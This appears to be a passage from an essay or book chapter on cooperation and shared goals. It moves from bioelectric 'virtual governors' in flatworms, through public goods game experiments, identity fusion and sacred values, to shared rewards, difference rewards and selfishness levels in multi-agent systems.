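In the preprint *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026), Lyons, Pio-Lopez and Levin argue that such a system doesn't need to represent a shared goal explicitly. They take the term "virtual governor" from electricity grids. When people use more power than the generators supply, the frequency of the current falls, and each generator responds by producing more. Together the generators meet total demand, although none of them has information about it. The preprint treats prices and the voltage patterns of tissues in the same way. The parts don't have to understand the system's goal, agree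 with it or care about it, because each part reduces the system's stress by reducing its own.

By this argument, a body has a goal and its cells behave in ways that serve it, but the cells do not share a goal. This usefully corrects the picture of cells as volunteers, but the preprint also claims that decentralised parts can be aligned only with a virtual governor. It argues that parts can't correct an imbalance unless some signal of it reaches them. This shows that the parts need a signal, but not that the system has preferences. The preprint also counts a hollow sphere's centre of gravity as a virtual governor, although a centre of gravity doesn't restore anything. Finally, it compares the governor to the dictator in Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, but that dictator is one of the voters, whose ranking always prevails, while the virtual governor is meant to be distinct from all the parts.

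The strongest evidence in the preprint comes from flatworms. A normal flatworm cut into pieces regrows into several one-headed worms. After researchers treated pieces with compounds that disturb electrical signalling, some regrew with two heads. These worms always regrew two heads when cut again, although their genes had not changed. Other treated worms looked normal, but their pieces could regrow with one head or two at each new cut. The treatment changed the state that the worms restored, much as turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it maintains, so something outside the DNA sequence must store that state.

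That store may be a representation. In tadpoles, voltage-sensitive dyes show an "electric face" where the eyes and mouth will later form, and the preprint describes this pattern as encoding the target. If it does, the tissue has an explicit plan, spread over many cells. But a pattern can guide growth without anything consulting it as an architect consults a drawing, and nobody has shown that a tissue compares possible faces before making one.

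### Does the word "goal" explain anything?

Many biologists would say that once we know the mechanism behind a behaviour and why selection favoured it, we don't need goals to explain it. Ball (2023), in *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, describes this as the usual view in modern biology, where purposeful behaviour needs no more real purpose than the pistons of an engine. Newman, Benítez and colleagues, in *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, mention a blunter version, that "agency" is a placeholder for causes we don't yet understand. They are willing to treat agency as real, but they deny that any cell in an animal is an independent agent at any stage. They also trace much of an animal's form to physics. Cells that stick together reversibly behave somewhat like a liquid, and such a material readily forms layers, hollows and segments without a plan.

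Ball replies that goals can help us predict. If you drop a cannonball and a pigeon from a tower, you can use Newton's laws to predict where the cannonball lands. For the pigeon, you do better to assume that it doesn't want to hit the ground, whether or not its brain represents that aim. Levin likewise thinks we should judge talk of goals by the experiments it leads to. The tadpole results are weak support, because biologists had long known that tumours differ electrically from healthy tissue and could have tried changing the voltage without thinking about goals. The flatworms are better support, because a biologist who suspects that the tissue stores a target has a reason to alter that target, wait and cut the worm again. Even there, one can describe the result as an electrical circuit with two stable states. "Goal" is then a short name for the state the circuit returns to, which is convenient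 when the route to it is long and varies from animal to animal.

### Don't shared genes explain the harmony?

The other main objection is that cells in a body cooperate because they are clones. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* gives the standard account, in which interests align because the parts are related, because they do better together, or both. Electrical coupling would then be one of many tools a body uses, like blood vessels, and not the source of its unity.

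Levin can point out that shared genes are not enough to keep cells working together. In genetically normal tadpoles, making one group of cells electrically less negative causes pigment cells elsewhere to multiply and invade other tissues, as in cancer. And a flatworm's genes are the same whether it regrows one head or two, so relatedness can't explain which shape its cells build. Levin presents his account as a complement to the evolutionary one, and on these points the two explain different things. Relatedness explains why selection seldom favours cells that work against the body, and coupling helps explain how cells without that conflict build the same structure.

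They do disagree about whether coupling is enough to make a larger self. Levin writes that a cell that connects to its neighbours to gain information inevitably becomes part of such a self. But a cell that exaggerated its stress could get its neighbours to make room for it, and among unrelated cells selection would favour doing so. Cooperation declined in the lines of *Neurospora* fungi that could fuse with others, even though these fungi were more thoroughly connected than cells with gap junctions.

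## Do people sacrifice for a group without expecting a return?

Researchers study sacrifice in people by asking what they would give up for a group, or by handing them real money and seeing how much they keep. In laboratory games, people often give up small sums for strangers, though researchers disagree about whether the players understand what they are doing. In surveys and interviews, some people say they would die for their country or battalion, but few ever have to act on it.

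### Giving in a game played once

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, had 44 students in Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens, and every token in the common pot paid 0.4 tokens to each member. A student who contributed a token therefore lost 0.6 tokens and gave the other three members 1.2 in total. The students played only once, so nobody could build a reputation or be repaid in a later round.

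Each student filled in a table stating how much she would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. The table determined the actual contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group. Thirteen students entered zero in every row, as a selfish player would. Twenty-two, half of the students, were *conditional cooperators*, who gave more when the others gave more. Only four of these matched the others exactly, and most of the rest tended to give less than the others did. Six students gave more as the others' average rose to about ten tokens, then less as it rose further. FORRT's *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one replication, in Russia, which found a similar share of conditional cooperators but a different mix of other types.

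Players give 37.7% of their money on average, according to a meta-analysis of 27 studies that *Aging and wisdom* cites, but when the game has several rounds, they usually start higher and end lower. Fischbacher and colleagues think conditional cooperation could explain the decline. In a group of four, one member might never give anything while the other three each match the average that the rest of the group gave in the last round. If those three start by giving 10 tokens each, they give 6.7 in the next round, then 4.4, then 3. Without the fourth member, they would keep giving 10.

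### Punishing people who don't give

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let players pay to reduce one another's earnings after each round. Players punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further a free rider's contribution fell below the group's standard, although the punishers gained nothing material. In groups that kept the same members, contributions rose to nearly the full amount. Without punishment, contributions declined, as they usually do in such experiments.

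Much of the extra giving is therefore enforced, like a honeybee worker's restraint. The punishment itself looks more like a sacrifice, because the punisher pays and the rest of the group benefits when the free rider reforms. But a player may punish out of anger rather than for the group's sake. In a 2008 study, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities. In some cities, players also punished people who had given more than the punishers themselves, which is hard to explain as service to the group.

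### Is the giving a mistake?

Some biologists suspect that many players give because they misunderstand the game. Burton-Chellew and West tested this in *Prosocial preferences do not explain human cooperation in public-goods games* (2012) by comparing the normal game with one in which players did not know they could help anyone. These players put virtual coins into a "black box" that paid an uncertain return. The box actually connected them to other players in an ordinary public goods game. Contributions in both versions began at around 40–50% and fell to about 15% by the sixteenth and last round, according to their later paper, *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022).

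The similarity could be a coincidence. Someone who knows nothing about a box might reasonably start near the middle of the range, and someone who knows the rules might start there out of generosity. Burton-Chellew and West also point to games in which players get back more than one coin for each coin they contribute. Selfish and generous players should both give everything in these games, so generosity can't explain why many players hold some back at first and then slowly learn to give more.

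Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban replaced participants' partners with computers in *Revisiting kindness and confusion in public goods experiments*, and attributed about half of all cooperation to confusion. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a much larger test, in which 845 people filled in the contribution table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that chose at random. Participants knew that money they gave to a computer group helped nobody else.

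| | Partners are people | Partners are computers |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 34% | 30% |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Never gave anything | 10% | 17% |

Only 7% of players cooperated conditionally with people and gave nothing to computers, the pattern we would expect from someone who understood the game and cared about fairness. Another 65% cooperated conditionally with both.

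If players start out confused, seeing their own earnings should teach them to give less. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, tested this by varying what 616 people saw after each of nine rounds. Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among players who saw only their own earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only what the others had given. Showing players their earnings as well as what the others had given also sped up the decline. Players who understood the rules could already have worked out their earnings, so this suggests that some did not understand them. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, compared 237 earlier games and found that contributions fell more slowly when players had less chance to learn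 from their payoffs, for example because the group was large.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked 568 of the players what had motivated them. Of these, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves, and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes. Only 12% chose making as much as possible for the group even at a cost to themselves, which is the answer closest to a shared purpose.

### Can better instructions remove the confusion?

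The economist Colin Camerer replied to the black-box study in *Experimental, cultural, and neural evidence of deliberate prosociality* (2013), arguing that other experiments, evidence from many cultures and brain studies support the view that people cooperate on purpose. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, again compared how much participants gave to people and to computers, but required everyone to answer a quiz about the incentives correctly before starting. By the team's own measure, 4% or fewer still misunderstood the game, and participants gave more to people than to computers.

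Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, object that 74% of participants in the second of the two experiments still got another question wrong, which asked whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. (It doesn't, because keeping a token always pays 0.6 more than contributing it.) Wang's team had asked for the best contribution when the others gave a total of 30, and someone could correctly answer "zero" while believing that the answer would change if the others gave more. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that the experiment had no comparison group with ordinary instructions, so it can't show that the quiz reduced confusion. In their *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues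 maintain that researchers should minimise confusion, not use it to explain cooperation.

The computer experiments show that a contribution table cannot measure how much people care about their group, because the contributions are nearly the same when the other players are computers. The experiments don't prove that people are selfish. A person may give to a computer out of a habit she learned among people, and the same habit would make her give to people.

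Deliberate conditional cooperation need not be cooperation for a shared purpose. A player who gives only if others give may want to be fair, be following a custom, or be reasoning as a team in Sugden's sense. Someone who cares about the group's total should give more when each token does the group more good. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports one-time games in which players did not give more, although fewer than 3% said they had not fully understood the task.

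### Feeling one with a group

Games like these involve strangers and a few francs, so they may leave out the groups for which people make real sacrifices. The psychologists William Swann and Ángel Gómez study such groups through *identity fusion*, a deep feeling of oneness with a group. *What Sustains Wars* describes a picture test for fusion. A person looks at pairs of circles, a small one for "me" and a larger one for the group, which overlap by different amounts, and picks the pair that best shows their relationship with the group. People who pick complete overlap count as fused. A questionnaire also measures fusion, with statements such as "I make my group strong."

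*Identity fusion can foster intergroup trust and willingness to cooperate* lists four features that distinguish fusion from merely identifying with a group. Fused people feel strong ties to individual members, see themselves and the group as strengthening each other, stay attached over time, and feel personally able to act for the group. Fusion also differs from group identification as theories of team reasoning describe it. Bram can ask what "we" should do about the dyke without any feeling of oneness. In the coordination experiments described earlier, feeling close to a partner hardly predicted team choices.

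In *Dying and Killing for One's Group* (2010), Swann, Gómez and colleagues gave Spaniards a version of the trolley problem in which they could save five people from a runaway trolley only by jumping in front of it. Participants who were fused with Spain were much more willing than others to jump for five Spaniards. They were also more willing to jump for five Europeans, but not for five Americans. How strongly people identified with Spain in the ordinary sense did not predict their answers.

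*Contemplating the Ultimate Sacrifice*, a 2014 paper by the same team, reports a series of experiments. In one, more than 90% of participants agreed that sacrificing oneself for five compatriots was the moral choice, but mainly those who were strongly fused said they would do it. When the researchers hurried participants, strongly fused people became more willing to die and weakly fused people became less willing. This makes it less likely that the strongly fused had calculated some benefit to themselves, though they could also have been giving a practised answer.

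The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and his colleagues used the measure in *Brothers in Arms* (2014), a survey of 179 members of Libyan battalions that had fought Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Nearly all were fused with both their families and their battalions. When they had to choose the one group they felt most bonded to, almost half of the front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28% of those who had provided support such as driving or repairs. Because the men were surveyed after the fighting, we can't tell whether fusion led them to the front or resulted from fighting there.

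### Would they really do it?

People give up nothing when they say they would jump in front of a trolley, or when they give away imaginary cows, as in the Maasai interviews. There is also evidence that answers to such dilemmas don't reliably predict what people do. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, told participants that five mice were about to get a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button that would shock one mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Participants' answers to trolley-style dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

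Part of the link between fusion and sacrifice may also come from the way researchers measure them. One statement in the fusion questionnaire is about doing more for the group than any other member would. Someone who agrees with it will probably also agree that she would fight for the group, so both answers may reflect the same attitude. The picture test avoids this problem, but a person who wants to look loyal can pick the overlapping circles as easily as she can say she would die for the group.

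Interviews with fighters at the front are more convincing than statements about hypothetical sacrifices because the fighters have already risked their lives. Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *The Devoted Actor's Will to Fight and the Spiritual Dimension of Human Conflict*, interviewed fighters in Iraq, including Kurdish and Iraqi troops fighting Islamic State and a few captured members of Islamic State. The most willing fighters held values they refused to trade for anything, felt fused with a group that shared those values, and thought a side's spiritual strength mattered more than its weapons. Some put their values ahead of their own families. The team found similar patterns in online studies of several thousand Spaniards, but those participants only said what they would do. The interviews also can't show how many equally devoted people stayed at home, because they included only people who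 had gone to the front.

Other researchers have linked fusion to willingness to sacrifice in many kinds of group. *Fusing concept to theory* reviews studies of football fans, Americans and twins, in which people who saw their group as family were more willing to die for it. Identical twins tend to be more fused with each other, and more willing to die for each other, than non-identical twins. This fits Hamilton's rule, but the members of a battalion are seldom close relatives. If people feel about comrades as they would about brothers, a motive that evolved among kin may also lead them to sacrifice for people they aren't related to.

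The original theory held that fusion is close to permanent, but *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* reports that fusion caused by shared suffering can fade. Fusion also does not always lead to violence. *Extreme overvalued beliefs and identities* notes that most people are fused with their families, and argues that fusion tends to produce violent self-sacrifice when members also believe the group's existence is threatened.

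*Shared Negative Experiences Lead to Identity Fusion via Personal Reflection* raises the question of whether a fused person sacrifices anything at all, because helping the group and helping herself are hardly different for her. But feeling at one with the group doesn't change what a person loses. For example, a soldier who dies for his battalion still loses his life, even if he feels this way.

### What happens when someone offers to pay?

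If people help because they expect a return, they should help more when the return is larger. The values that the fighters in Iraq refused to trade don't fit this pattern. Psychologists call such values *sacred*, whether or not they are religious. According to *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, some researchers identify them by asking whether a person would compromise on them for a material benefit.

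Ginges, Atran, Medin and Shikaki (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, presented hypothetical peace deals to about 600 Jewish settlers and more than 1,200 Palestinian refugees and students. Each deal required the participant's side to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some versions added money or other material help. This help reduced opposition among participants who did not hold the issue sacred, but increased anger and support for violent opposition among those who did. Participants who held the issue sacred opposed the deal less when the other side also gave up something it held sacred, although this brought no material gain.

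These deals were hypothetical, and a person might reject money in a survey but accept it in a real negotiation. But refusing it in an anonymous survey is unlikely to be a bargaining tactic, since it can't raise the offer. *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values* provides some further evidence. Supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona showed less activity in brain areas associated with weighing downsides when they rated their willingness to fight for sacred values than for other values. These areas do many things, so lower activity doesn't prove that the participants had stopped considering the downsides of fighting.

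Small payments can also weaken ordinary goodwill, which economists call *crowding out*. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. The fine may have replaced parents' guilt about keeping the staff waiting. If that guilt had deterred a parent as much as a charge of 15 shekels would, the 10-shekel fine was a weaker deterrent. If the guilt didn't return when the fine ended, the parent then had neither deterrent.

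Gneezy and Rustichini found a similar effect among people with a common cause, which parents and day-care staff mostly lack. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), school students collected donations for charity. Students who received 1% of what they collected brought in about a third less than students who received nothing. Those who received 10% collected more than the 1% group but still less than the unpaid students.

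In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012), Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polania-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments on how incentives affect goodwill. Incentives often crowded out goodwill, but in some experiments the two strengthened each other. The review gives several reasons for this difference. An incentive can reveal that the person offering it distrusts people or wants to control them. It can make a duty look like a purchase, and over time it can change what people care about. An incentive that members choose themselves, to protect contributors from free riders, doesn't signal the same distrust or wish to control. This may be one reason why punishment by fellow players raises contributions in public goods games.

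Incentives also work well in some cases where we might expect them to do harm. Ireland introduced a small charge for plastic bags in 2002, after a publicity campaign about litter, and shoppers soon used about 90% fewer. Lacetera, Macis and Slonim (2013) reviewed field studies of rewards for blood donors and found that 18 of 19 rewards had increased donations. A reward that increases donations may still change why people give. To find out, researchers would have to withdraw the reward and see whether donors kept coming.

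### Does helping your own group mean harming others?

Spaniards who felt fused with their country would not sacrifice themselves for Americans, so selflessness within a group may not extend to outsiders. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles (2007) simulated how altruism and hostility to outsiders might have evolved together. Each agent could be altruistic, parochial, both or neither. Altruists gave up some of their own payoff to benefit their group, and parochial agents were hostile to outsiders. Neither trait could last on its own, because altruists did worse than selfish members of their group and parochial agents lost the benefits of trade with outsiders.

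However, agents with both traits were willing to fight and die for their group, and groups with many of them tended to win wars and replace the losers. The two traits could then spread together, much as the share of cooperators fell within groups A and B but rose overall. The simulated populations tended to be either warlike, with many parochial altruists, or fairly peaceful, with few. The result holds only if wars among early humans were frequent and deadly enough, which archaeologists dispute. The simulations show only that sacrifice for a group could have evolved this way.

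In experiments, people show a milder preference for their own group. *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined 212 results and found that people cooperate more with members of their own group than with others, by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person dealing with a fellow member would cooperate more than a randomly chosen person dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time. People treated outsiders much as they treated strangers whose group they didn't know, so the difference came from favouring insiders, not from trying to hurt outsiders.

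In most games, though, players can't harm outsiders without also affecting their own group, or can't harm them at all. In *“In-Group Love” and “Out-Group Hate” as Motives for Individual Participation in Intergroup Conflict*, Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008) designed a game that separates these two motives. There are two groups of three, and each player has ten tokens worth 2 units each. She can keep a token or put it into one of two pots. Either pot pays 1 unit per token to each member of her group, including her, so she loses 1 unit and her group gains 1 overall. The second pot also takes 1 unit from each member of the other group.

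Players put far more into the harmless pot than the harmful one. When members of a group could talk before playing, they gave more to the harmless pot but no more to the harmful one. In this game, at least, people were willing to pay to help their group but seldom chose to hurt the other group when they could avoid it. The players were students in temporary groups, with no past injuries to avenge and no threat to fear, so the result may not apply to groups at war. *Engaging in extreme activism in support of others' political struggles* also looks at people who feel fused with a group they don't belong to and who may take serious risks for its cause.

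### Returns that are hard to see

A person who gives up money or safety may expect something in return. A one-time game like the one in Zurich rules out later repayment, and anonymity rules out a better reputation. But people may bring habits to the laboratory from everyday life, where others usually find out what they did. *Disclosing Group Members' Identities Reduces Cooperation* reports a field experiment in Namibia in which players gave less when they knew who their partners were. This counts against the idea that people give mostly to please those they know. But each contribution stayed secret in both versions, so the experiment didn't measure how much people would give in order to be seen giving.

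People favour their own group partly because they expect something in return. Balliet and his colleagues found an effect size of 0.42 in games where the players' results depended on one another, but only 0.19 when one player divided money and the other could do nothing. Favouritism was also stronger when both players knew they belonged to the same group, so each could expect the other to favour them too. The effect of 0.19 is harder to explain as exchange, but it is small.

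For people who risk their lives, the possible returns are larger. A Libyan fighter who survived could expect respect and perhaps influence in the new Libya, and the survey can't separate those hopes from loyalty to his battalion. When someone intends to die, his family can still gain respect, and the families of some suicide attackers have received money. Hamilton's rule could favour the act if relatives gained enough, even though the attacker would get nothing.

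A believer may also expect a reward after death. Gómez and his colleagues found devotion to sacred values among secular as well as religious fighters, so that hope can't explain all of it. Ginges, Hansen and Norenzayan (2009), in *Religion and Support for Suicide Attacks*, tested the role of belief. If people support suicide attacks because they hope for paradise, those who pray most should support them most. Among Palestinians, how often people attended the mosque predicted support, but how often they prayed did not. Attendance brings people together with their community, so the finding suggests that ties to the group matter more than private belief. But the surveys measured approval of attacks that other people carry out, which requires no sacrifice from the person who approves.

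## Is a shared reward enough to make artificial agents cooperate?

Researchers have to infer why a person gives money to a group or risks her life for it, but designers of artificial agents can choose the motive, because they decide what earns a reward. The simplest way to give several agents a common interest is a *shared reward*, a training or payoff signal that is the same for every agent in the group. If five robots each score a point whenever any of them delivers a parcel, none of them can gain at another's expense. In many games, though, agents cooperate when they share much less of their reward, and in others they fail to cooperate even when they share all of it.

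### How much concern is enough?

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add α times the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total is also a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two cooperators get 3 each, for a total of 6, while a lone defector gets 5 and her partner gets 0, for a total of 5. A player whose partner cooperates therefore gets 3 + 6α by cooperating and 5 + 5α by defecting, so mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium at α = 2.

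This is less concern for the other player than it sounds, because a player's own payoff is part of the total. At α = 2, she counts her own payoff three times and the other player's twice. Two selfish players could get the same effect from a contract under which each keeps three-fifths of what she earns and gives the rest to the other. If both cooperate, each ends up with 3. If only one defects, she keeps three-fifths of 5, which is also 3, and receives nothing from her partner. If the contract let each player keep less than three-fifths, she would do better by cooperating.

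In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call this limit the game's self-interest level. The contract makes players act as if they cared about each other, but it is a form of exchange, in which each gives up part of her reward because the other does.

The two measures also set different standards. Apt and Schäfer ask only whether the best outcome can be stable, while Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be the best choice whatever the others do. The dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and −1 has a selfishness level of only one-third, but mutual defection stays stable however large α is, because a player who faces a defector gets −1 + 3α by cooperating and 2 + 4α by defecting. Willis and colleagues don't count this game as a social dilemma, because a lone cooperator lowers the total.

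Larger groups must share more of their earnings for contributing to be in each player's interest. In a public goods game with four players and a pot that doubles, each player can keep at most half of her earnings. With 100 players, she can keep only 2%, close to the 1% she would keep under an equal split.

Agents can cooperate with much less sharing when each affects only a few others. Suppose 100 players stand in a circle, and each can either take 1 for herself or give 3 to the player on her left. If players share equally with everyone else, each can keep only about 3% of her earnings if giving is to earn her as much as taking. She can keep 75% if she gives the rest to the player on her right, who is the one able to help her. Each player then needs a stake in only one neighbour's earnings, rather than the whole group's.

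In some games, including a version of the tragedy of the commons, the selfishness level is infinite. Suppose two boats fish the same bay, and each tonne of fish is worth 12 minus the total catch in tonnes. The total value is highest, at 36, when they catch 6 tonnes, say 3 each. A crew that catches an extra 100 kilograms gains 0.29 and lowers the total value by only 0.01, so it will hold back only if α is at least 29. For an extra 10 kilograms, α has to be at least 299. The smaller the extra catch, the larger α has to be, so no finite α removes the temptation completely. But at α = 2 the boats would earn 35.7 between them, compared with 32 if both were selfish, so moderate concern for the total can bring players close to the best outcome even when the selfishness level is infinite.

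### When concern makes traffic worse

In a congestion game, players choose among roads, machines or other resources that get slower as more players use them. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, give each player a weight α between 0 and 1. She tries to minimise (1 − α) times her own cost plus α times the group's total cost. (On this scale, the α of 2 in the prisoner's dilemma becomes two-thirds.) If delays rise linearly with traffic and everyone has the same α, the worst stable outcome can cost up to

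(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

times as much as the best possible outcome. For selfish players this ratio is 2.5, and for complete altruists it is 3.

*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives an example of how altruists can do so badly. Three drivers can each take a short route or a long one. A main road takes 2 minutes for every car on it, and a lane takes 1 minute per car.

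| Driver | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main road A, lane a | Main roads B and C, lane b |
| 2 | Main road B, lane b | Main roads A and C, lane c |
| 3 | Main road C, lane c | Main roads A and B, lane a |

If all three drivers take their short routes, each drives for 3 minutes and the total is 9 minutes. If all three take their long routes, every main road has two cars on it, so each driver needs 9 minutes and the total is 27 minutes.

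Suppose that everyone is on a long route and driver 1 considers switching. She would share main road A with both of the others and lane a with driver 3, and her trip would take 8 minutes instead of 9. A selfish driver would switch. The other two would then gain by switching too, and all three trips would end up taking 3 minutes each. But driver 1's switch would lengthen driver 3's trip from 9 minutes to 10, so the total would stay at 27. A complete altruist therefore has no reason to switch, and all three can remain on the long routes.

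Sharing costs can cause the same trouble. Suppose four players choose between two machines, one costing 1 and the other 8, and the users of each machine split its price equally. If all four use the expensive machine, each pays 2. A player who switched to the cheap one would pay only 1, but the group's total would rise from 8 to 9 because it would be paying for both machines. At α = ½ these effects cancel out, so she gains nothing by switching. Complete altruists would never switch on their own, however much the expensive machine cost.

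Altruism also makes good outcomes more stable. In linear congestion games, the total cost of the best stable outcome is at most 2/(1 + α) times the minimum, a bound that falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues explain that both effects occur because altruists take more people's costs into account, so more outcomes are stable, including some very bad ones.

Altruism reliably helps when all drivers are equally altruistic and so numerous that no single one noticeably affects traffic. For linear delays, the worst ratio of total delay at equilibrium to the minimum possible falls from 4/3 to 1 as altruism increases. This happens because traffic can shift a little at a time, and whenever the total delay is above its minimum, some small shift will lower it. Altruism also helps when every player picks one machine from the same list, but only if nobody chooses at random. Ten players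 who each choose at random among ten identical machines are in equilibrium at any level of altruism, yet their total delay averages 19, when the minimum is 10.

Mixed populations are harder to predict, and in some road networks adding altruists to a selfish population increases congestion. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) study networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, and look for conditions that guarantee altruists will reduce congestion. Traffic may also never settle, because games with altruists often have no stable outcome in which each player sticks to one choice, as Hoefer and Skopalik find in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*. They also find that such an outcome always exists if delays rise linearly.

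### The same goal with different information

The three altruistic drivers all had the same goal, the lowest total, but were still stuck, as players in Hi-Lo can be. A shared reward doesn't solve this problem, or the problem that agents with the same goal often know different things.

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this second problem in what they called team theory. The members of a team have one common payoff, but each must act on her own information. The task is to find the best set of rules, where each member's rule assigns an action to each thing she might observe.

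Suppose a workshop can build one boat for 20 and a second for another 40. Two salespeople in different towns each receive one offer, equally likely to be 50 or 35, and must accept or refuse it immediately.

| Rule | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Both accept every offer | 25 |
| Both accept only 50 | 25 |
| One accepts every offer, the other only 50 | 27.5 |
| They compare offers before deciding | 28.75 |

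If the salespeople can't talk, they do best by following different rules, even though they have the same goal and face the same market. Neither could work out her rule from her own offer alone, however devoted she was to the workshop. The table also shows that a phone call is worth making only if it costs less than 1.25. Tambe's STEAM agents made this kind of comparison before sending a message.

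This example can be solved by hand because each salesperson has only four possible rules, which leaves 16 pairs to compare. But suppose each of two agents acts three times. Each time, it first makes one of two possible observations, then chooses between two actions based on everything it has observed so far. Each agent then has 16,384 possible rules, and there are about 268 million pairs. A fourth step raises the number of pairs to about a billion billion. In 2002, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind efficiently, even with only two agents and a shared reward. Designers usually have to settle for a good set of rules, which the agents often learn by trial and error.

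### Which agent earned the reward?

Learning from a shared reward is difficult because an agent can't tell how much of the result was its own doing. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

Suppose three robots share a reward for inspecting sites worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and each site counts only once however many robots visit it. On Monday, robots 1 and 2 both go to the 10-point site and robot 3 goes to the 6-point site, for a total of 16. On Tuesday, robot 1 switches to the 4-point site, which is a better choice because robot 2 can inspect the 10-point site alone. But robot 3 breaks down on the way to its site, and the total falls to 14. Robot 1 would learn from the shared reward that switching was a mistake, even though the switch added 4 points.

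A *difference reward*, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer helped to develop, corrects this. It gives each agent the group's result minus what the result would have been without that agent. On Monday, the group would still have scored 16 without robot 1, so robot 1 gets 0. On Tuesday, the group scored 14 but would have scored 10 without robot 1, so robot 1 gets 4. The breakdown no longer affects what robot 1 learns.

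A difference reward subtracts from the group's result a part that doesn't depend on what the agent does. So if the other agents' actions stay the same, anything that raises an agent's difference reward raises the group's result by the same amount. Chen and colleagues describe a similar idea in road tolls, which the economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. Each driver pays for the delay she causes others, so even a selfish driver has to take that delay into account.

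Difference rewards require someone to know or estimate what would have happened without each agent, which is easy in a simulation and much harder in a real warehouse. They also don't help agents coordinate. On Monday, robots 1 and 2 would each have gained by moving alone to the 4-point site, but if both had moved, nobody would have inspected the 10-point site and the total would have fallen to 10.

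A shared reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. Suppose one of two robots has learned to deliver parcels, while the other still moves at random and gets in the way. The pair delivers ten parcels an hour when the second robot stays still and seven when it practises. So the second robot learns to stay still, even if two skilled robots could have delivered eighteen. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) mentions such "lazy" agents as a particular risk of team rewards.

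One remedy is value decomposition. During training, the system learns separate values for each agent's actions so that their sum predicts the team's reward. Each agent then chooses its own highest-valued action. An idle robot can learn that delivering parcels has a high value for it, even while the other robot earns most of the reward.

A simple sum fails, however, when the value of an action depends heavily on what the other agent does. Suppose two robots can each lift a crate, sweep or wait. They score 9 if both lift, −12 if only one lifts and 0 otherwise. If both try their actions equally often, lifting averages −5 and sweeping or waiting averages −4. Both robots therefore learn to avoid the crate, although lifting it together would earn the highest score. A level-1 player, who assumes that her partner chooses at random, reasons the same way.

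### Rewarding agents for each other's success

Researchers can also let each agent keep its own reward and add an inner one that depends on how the others are doing. In the late 2010s, several groups tried to find inner rewards that would get agents to cooperate in social dilemmas. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used an evolutionary process to find them in two five-player video games.

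In Cleanup, agents score by collecting apples, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clean the water supply, and cleaning earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped bare.

Each agent had a policy network that chose its actions and a much smaller reward network that turned all five players' recent or expected scores into an extra reward. Agents learned during play from their apples plus this extra reward. Over a longer period, the two networks evolved separately. Policy networks survived based on the individual agent's score, while reward networks survived based on the whole group's score.

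Evolutionary theory predicts that generous reward networks would disappear if each agent kept its own and met partners at random, because the agents with generous networks would clean while others ate. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues gave all five players in a game the same reward network. They report that this solved both dilemmas without a hand-designed inner reward.

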